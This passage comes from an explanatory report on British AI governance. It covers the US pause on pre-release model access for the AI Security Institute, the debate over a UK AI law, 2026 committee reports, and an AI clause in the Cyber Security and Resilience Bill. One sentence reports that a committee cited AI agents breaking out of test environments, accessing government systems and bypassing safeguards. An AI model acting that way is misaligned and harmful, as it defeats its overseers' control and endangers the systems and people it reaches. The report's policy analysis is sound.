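The weakness that Clifford had described became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

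The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed course, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but conclude that it can no longer assume it will get early access. They recommend that it do more to support British testing firms and international research. This would make the Institute less dependent on developers but would not replace early access to their newest models.

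In November 2026, the Institute still could not compel access, despite a proposal that year for legal powers over AI companies. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, the AI Security Institute said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and would work with them on shared technical standards.

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to build their next models. The Institute wrote that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that it was "highly uncertain" how far it would go. Burnham read that passage to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published it in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the Institute would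 publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The recent Budget had provided another £500 million for cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, with no separate figure for testing. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

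## The dispute over whether Britain should legislate

AI companies can decline the Institute's help because Parliament has never passed a law on the development of advanced AI. Politicians, campaigners and think tanks have argued since 2023 about whether it should. None of Farah's known articles is about this dispute.

The people calling for "AI regulation" wanted at least three different laws, and an argument against one often has little force against the others.

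### Three proposals

The smallest proposal was a statutory duty on regulators, which ministers raised in the 2023 white paper and then shelved. It would have placed no new obligations on companies. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested a much stronger statutory duty, which would require AI developers themselves to prevent harm.

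Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a general AI bill, covering AI across the economy, on 22 November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill was a private member's bill, introduced by a parliamentarian who was not a minister. Such bills seldom become law without the government's help. Holmes proposed an AI Authority to look for gaps between regulators, keep their approaches consistent and accredit independent auditors. The bill would have written the white paper's principles into law and required ministers to make regulations obliging any business that developed, deployed or used AI to appoint an AI officer, responsible for safe and unbiased use. Anyone training a model would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used.

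Holmes's bill was milder than "general AI Act" may suggest. Existing regulators would have kept their roles, and Holmes did not propose a list of banned uses. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but the general election stopped it before MPs debated it. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025.

The third proposal was to place binding requirements only on frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. Existing regulators would oversee the businesses that use those models.

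| | Duty on regulators | General AI Act | Frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | The 2023 white paper | Lord Holmes's bill | Labour's 2024 manifesto |
| Who would have to obey | Existing regulators | Businesses that build, supply or use AI | A handful of large developers |
| Effect on a retailer that screens CVs with AI | None directly | It would need an AI officer | None |
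| Effect on the maker of a frontier model | None directly | An AI officer and records of training data | Safety duties, which Labour did not spell out |

### The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting started from the law Britain already had. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes broad technology regulation, made this argument in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023). He wanted governments to enforce existing rules and regulate sectors, not technologies. He argued that whether a decision is lawful should not depend on whether a person or software makes it. British ministers reasoned similarly. An employer may not discriminate against women, whether a manager or a program draws up the shortlist.

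In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, accepted that many existing laws may apply to AI. But it objected that people often do not know an organisation has used AI on them, and cannot find out why the system reached its result. People can do little with a right if they do not know it has been breached. Castro's principle also works better for decisions that people used to make than for the training of a general-purpose model, which has no close human equivalent.

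Ministers also thought early rules would date quickly, as the EU's draft AI Act had when large language models became prominent. But Parliament can make a law last longer by setting a broad duty and leaving the details to regulations that ministers update. The Health and Safety at Work Act is more than fifty years old and still covers software used at work. However, Parliament can usually only accept or reject such regulations, so ministers gain considerable power with little scrutiny. That became the main complaint about the clause ministers proposed in October 2026.

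The Center for Data Innovation published the best-known cost figures, though they concerned the EU's draft law. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller estimated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk system. At a 10% profit margin, that would be 40% of its annual profit. Large companies can spread the same cost over far more sales, so it would hurt them less, and they might even gain if smaller rivals struggled.

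Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written for the Brussels think tank CEPS. They pointed out that most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch. Only a company that supplied high-risk AI and had no such system would have to pay that cost. Mueller's figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical cost.

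The argument about small firms counts against parts of Holmes's bill. On the face of it, a shop with three employees and a chatbot would have needed an AI officer, unless ministers had written an exemption into the regulations. The argument hardly counts against requirements for frontier developers, which are among the richest companies in the world. It also does not clearly favour the regulator-led approach. In the white paper, ministers passed on industry's warning that incoherent regulation could drive smaller businesses out of the market, and a small firm is more likely to face incoherent rules from several regulators than from a single law.

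The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used the economic argument for regulation rather than against it. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argued that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. If so, safety rules might help growth. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the £38 billion depends on regulation.

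The last argument for waiting to legislate was that government needed evidence first. In a speech shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This position was reasonable in 2023, when the Taskforce was a few months old, but it became harder to defend as the Institute tested more models. By November 2026 the committee could cite AI agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

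Sunak's question still has some merit, because Parliament can have evidence of a danger without knowing which rule would reduce it. But he treated evidence as something to collect before legislating, and some laws are a way to collect it. The committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the British system. If companies choose which failures to disclose, the government will learn least about the most embarrassing ones, however long it waits.

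### The case for a law

Campaigners and parliamentarians who wanted legislation argued that some harms fall outside every regulator's remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute had identified such gaps in 2023, and three years later the Joint Committee on Human Rights still called the law "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating it. The committee's examples included software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.

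Ministers were relying on their central team and steering committee to deal with such gaps. Parliament can also close them one at a time. In 2025, for instance, it criminalised creating a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. This approach works reasonably well for a harm that is easy to describe and causes public outrage. It is less promising for a faulty disciplinary tool, because the workers affected may never learn that the same tool affected others.

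Supporters of a law also argued that nobody can enforce a voluntary promise, such as the companies' promises on testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added that if the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, nothing obliges the company to act.

Elle Smith made the opposing case in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), published by UnHerd, a British comment website. Smith argued that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding weaknesses in its software. If British rules become a nuisance, Smith argued, companies may release their models elsewhere first. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

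These figures are less alarming than Smith suggested. Britain had no AI Act, so other laws or ordinary commercial decisions must account for its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, and its AI Act may not explain the whole difference. Even one late model could still matter, though, to a hospital or bank trying to repair a newly discovered flaw.

A British law might not have prevented the interruption of access in September 2026 either, because a duty to hand over models would have left OpenAI and Anthropic choosing which of two governments to obey. Parliament's practical leverage is over sales in Britain, where it could make testing a condition of offering a model to customers. That would probably influence a company that wanted the British market, but it would do little about an open-weight model that a Chinese developer had already put online.

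Another complaint was that rules on users leave developers untouched. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said the companies that build AI had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy it, which often have fewer resources and less chance of spotting a fault. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

Ministers had put off the question of liability in the white paper. A stronger argument on the developers' side is that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The committee's principle allows for this, because it does not always make the developer responsible. A retailer can count the men and women on its shortlist more easily than its software supplier can, but the supplier is better placed to find out whether the tool marks down applicants for career breaks. A law based on the principle would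 have to divide duties between them, which is harder than choosing one to blame.

### The government's shift towards binding requirements

By February 2024 ministers had accepted part of the case for a law. In its response to the consultation, the government kept the regulator-led approach for most AI and promised to legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". But it also set out what it called a pro-innovation case for binding requirements on the few organisations developing highly capable general-purpose systems.

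The reasoning followed from the white paper's focus on context, since a model with thousands of uses has no single context for a regulator to judge. The government could add requirements for the model's developer to the existing rules on use without abandoning its approach.

Ministers set several conditions for legislating. They would need to find existing protections and legal powers inadequate, and doubt that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures effectively. They would also need a targeted remedy that did not unduly harm innovation or competition. Each is sensible, but together they let a government delay legislation almost indefinitely, since ministers would decide when the conditions had been met.

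Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the British approach. Their support suggests the approach was workable for them, but it is weak evidence that the approach protected anyone else, because it placed no binding duties on them as developers.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This frontier-only proposal was close to what the Conservatives had said they might eventually do. After Labour won, the King's Speech (the government's annual list of planned laws) included a looser promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said he wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments on testing into law.

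No bill followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation to stay close to Donald Trump's administration, which opposed such regulation. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill that also dealt with copyright. Neither reason had much to do with the evidence on risk, the Conservatives' main reason for waiting. Widening the bill also gave up the frontier-only proposal's main political advantage, that it affected very few companies and avoided the bitter argument between AI developers and the creative industries.

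### Two committees and a minister in 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Under its proposal, Parliament would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions. This would be a general AI Act, considerably tougher than the one Holmes had proposed.

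The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed on 18 November with a report that focused more on frontier models. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment, and weak protection for whistleblowers. It doubted that a single law could fill them all, and suggested combining targeted legislation with a duty on developers, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

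The minister responsible was Kanishka Narayan, whom Andy Burnham had promoted in July to a role in which he attends Cabinet. Narayan had previously told MPs that existing regulators should govern most AI at the point where people use it, which was the government's long-standing reason for not bringing a general bill. That reasoning addresses the human rights committee's concerns better than those of the business committee, which was mainly concerned with the development of models before anyone uses them.

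In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He did not announce an AI bill or explain why there would not be one. Instead, he said he was extending the work of two pilot programmes that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software, and that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

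These measures should help Britain withstand an incident, but they place no duty on the company whose model causes it. Narayan came closest to legislation when he discussed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords. He was considering how to strengthen it against AI cyber-attacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

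Ministers had introduced that bill in November 2025 to update the cyber-security rules for essential services, such as energy, water and health, and for some of the technology companies that serve them. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), an organisation would have 24 hours to give notice of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The rules would cover some incidents that had not yet disrupted a service.

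At first, it was unclear whether any of this applied to AI models. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, two peers who had long campaigned on technology, tried to find out with a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain a bill. UK Parliament's amendment paper for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows they proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. In their explanatory note, they asked whether the definition included large language models and AI agents.

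The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would later consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under an Act.

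Smith read the new clause much more broadly. In her view, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. If an essential service such as an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier and so become subject to these powers.

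The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem. The clause's stated purpose is limited to cyber-security, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased tool. But a handful of developers supply models to much of the economy, and each leading model is probably used by at least one energy company in Britain. A power over suppliers to essential services could therefore cover most frontier developers. It would be the closest Britain has come to the binding requirements that ministers first described in 2024, although its strictness would depend on regulations that nobody has yet written.

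Smith also objected to the timing, and the parliamentary record largely supports her. According to UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), MPs finished their detailed work on 16 June and peers held their committee sessions on 1 and 3 September. Ministers added the AI clause after both. Smith expected a single day of debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. But MPs had another on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments. These probably included the AI clause, since governments seldom lose votes on their own amendments.

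The bill was not yet law at the start of December. Business Quarter reported that the Lords would consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Even if the two Houses agree, ministers will still have to consult industry and write the regulations, so AI developers are unlikely to face new duties under the clause straight away.
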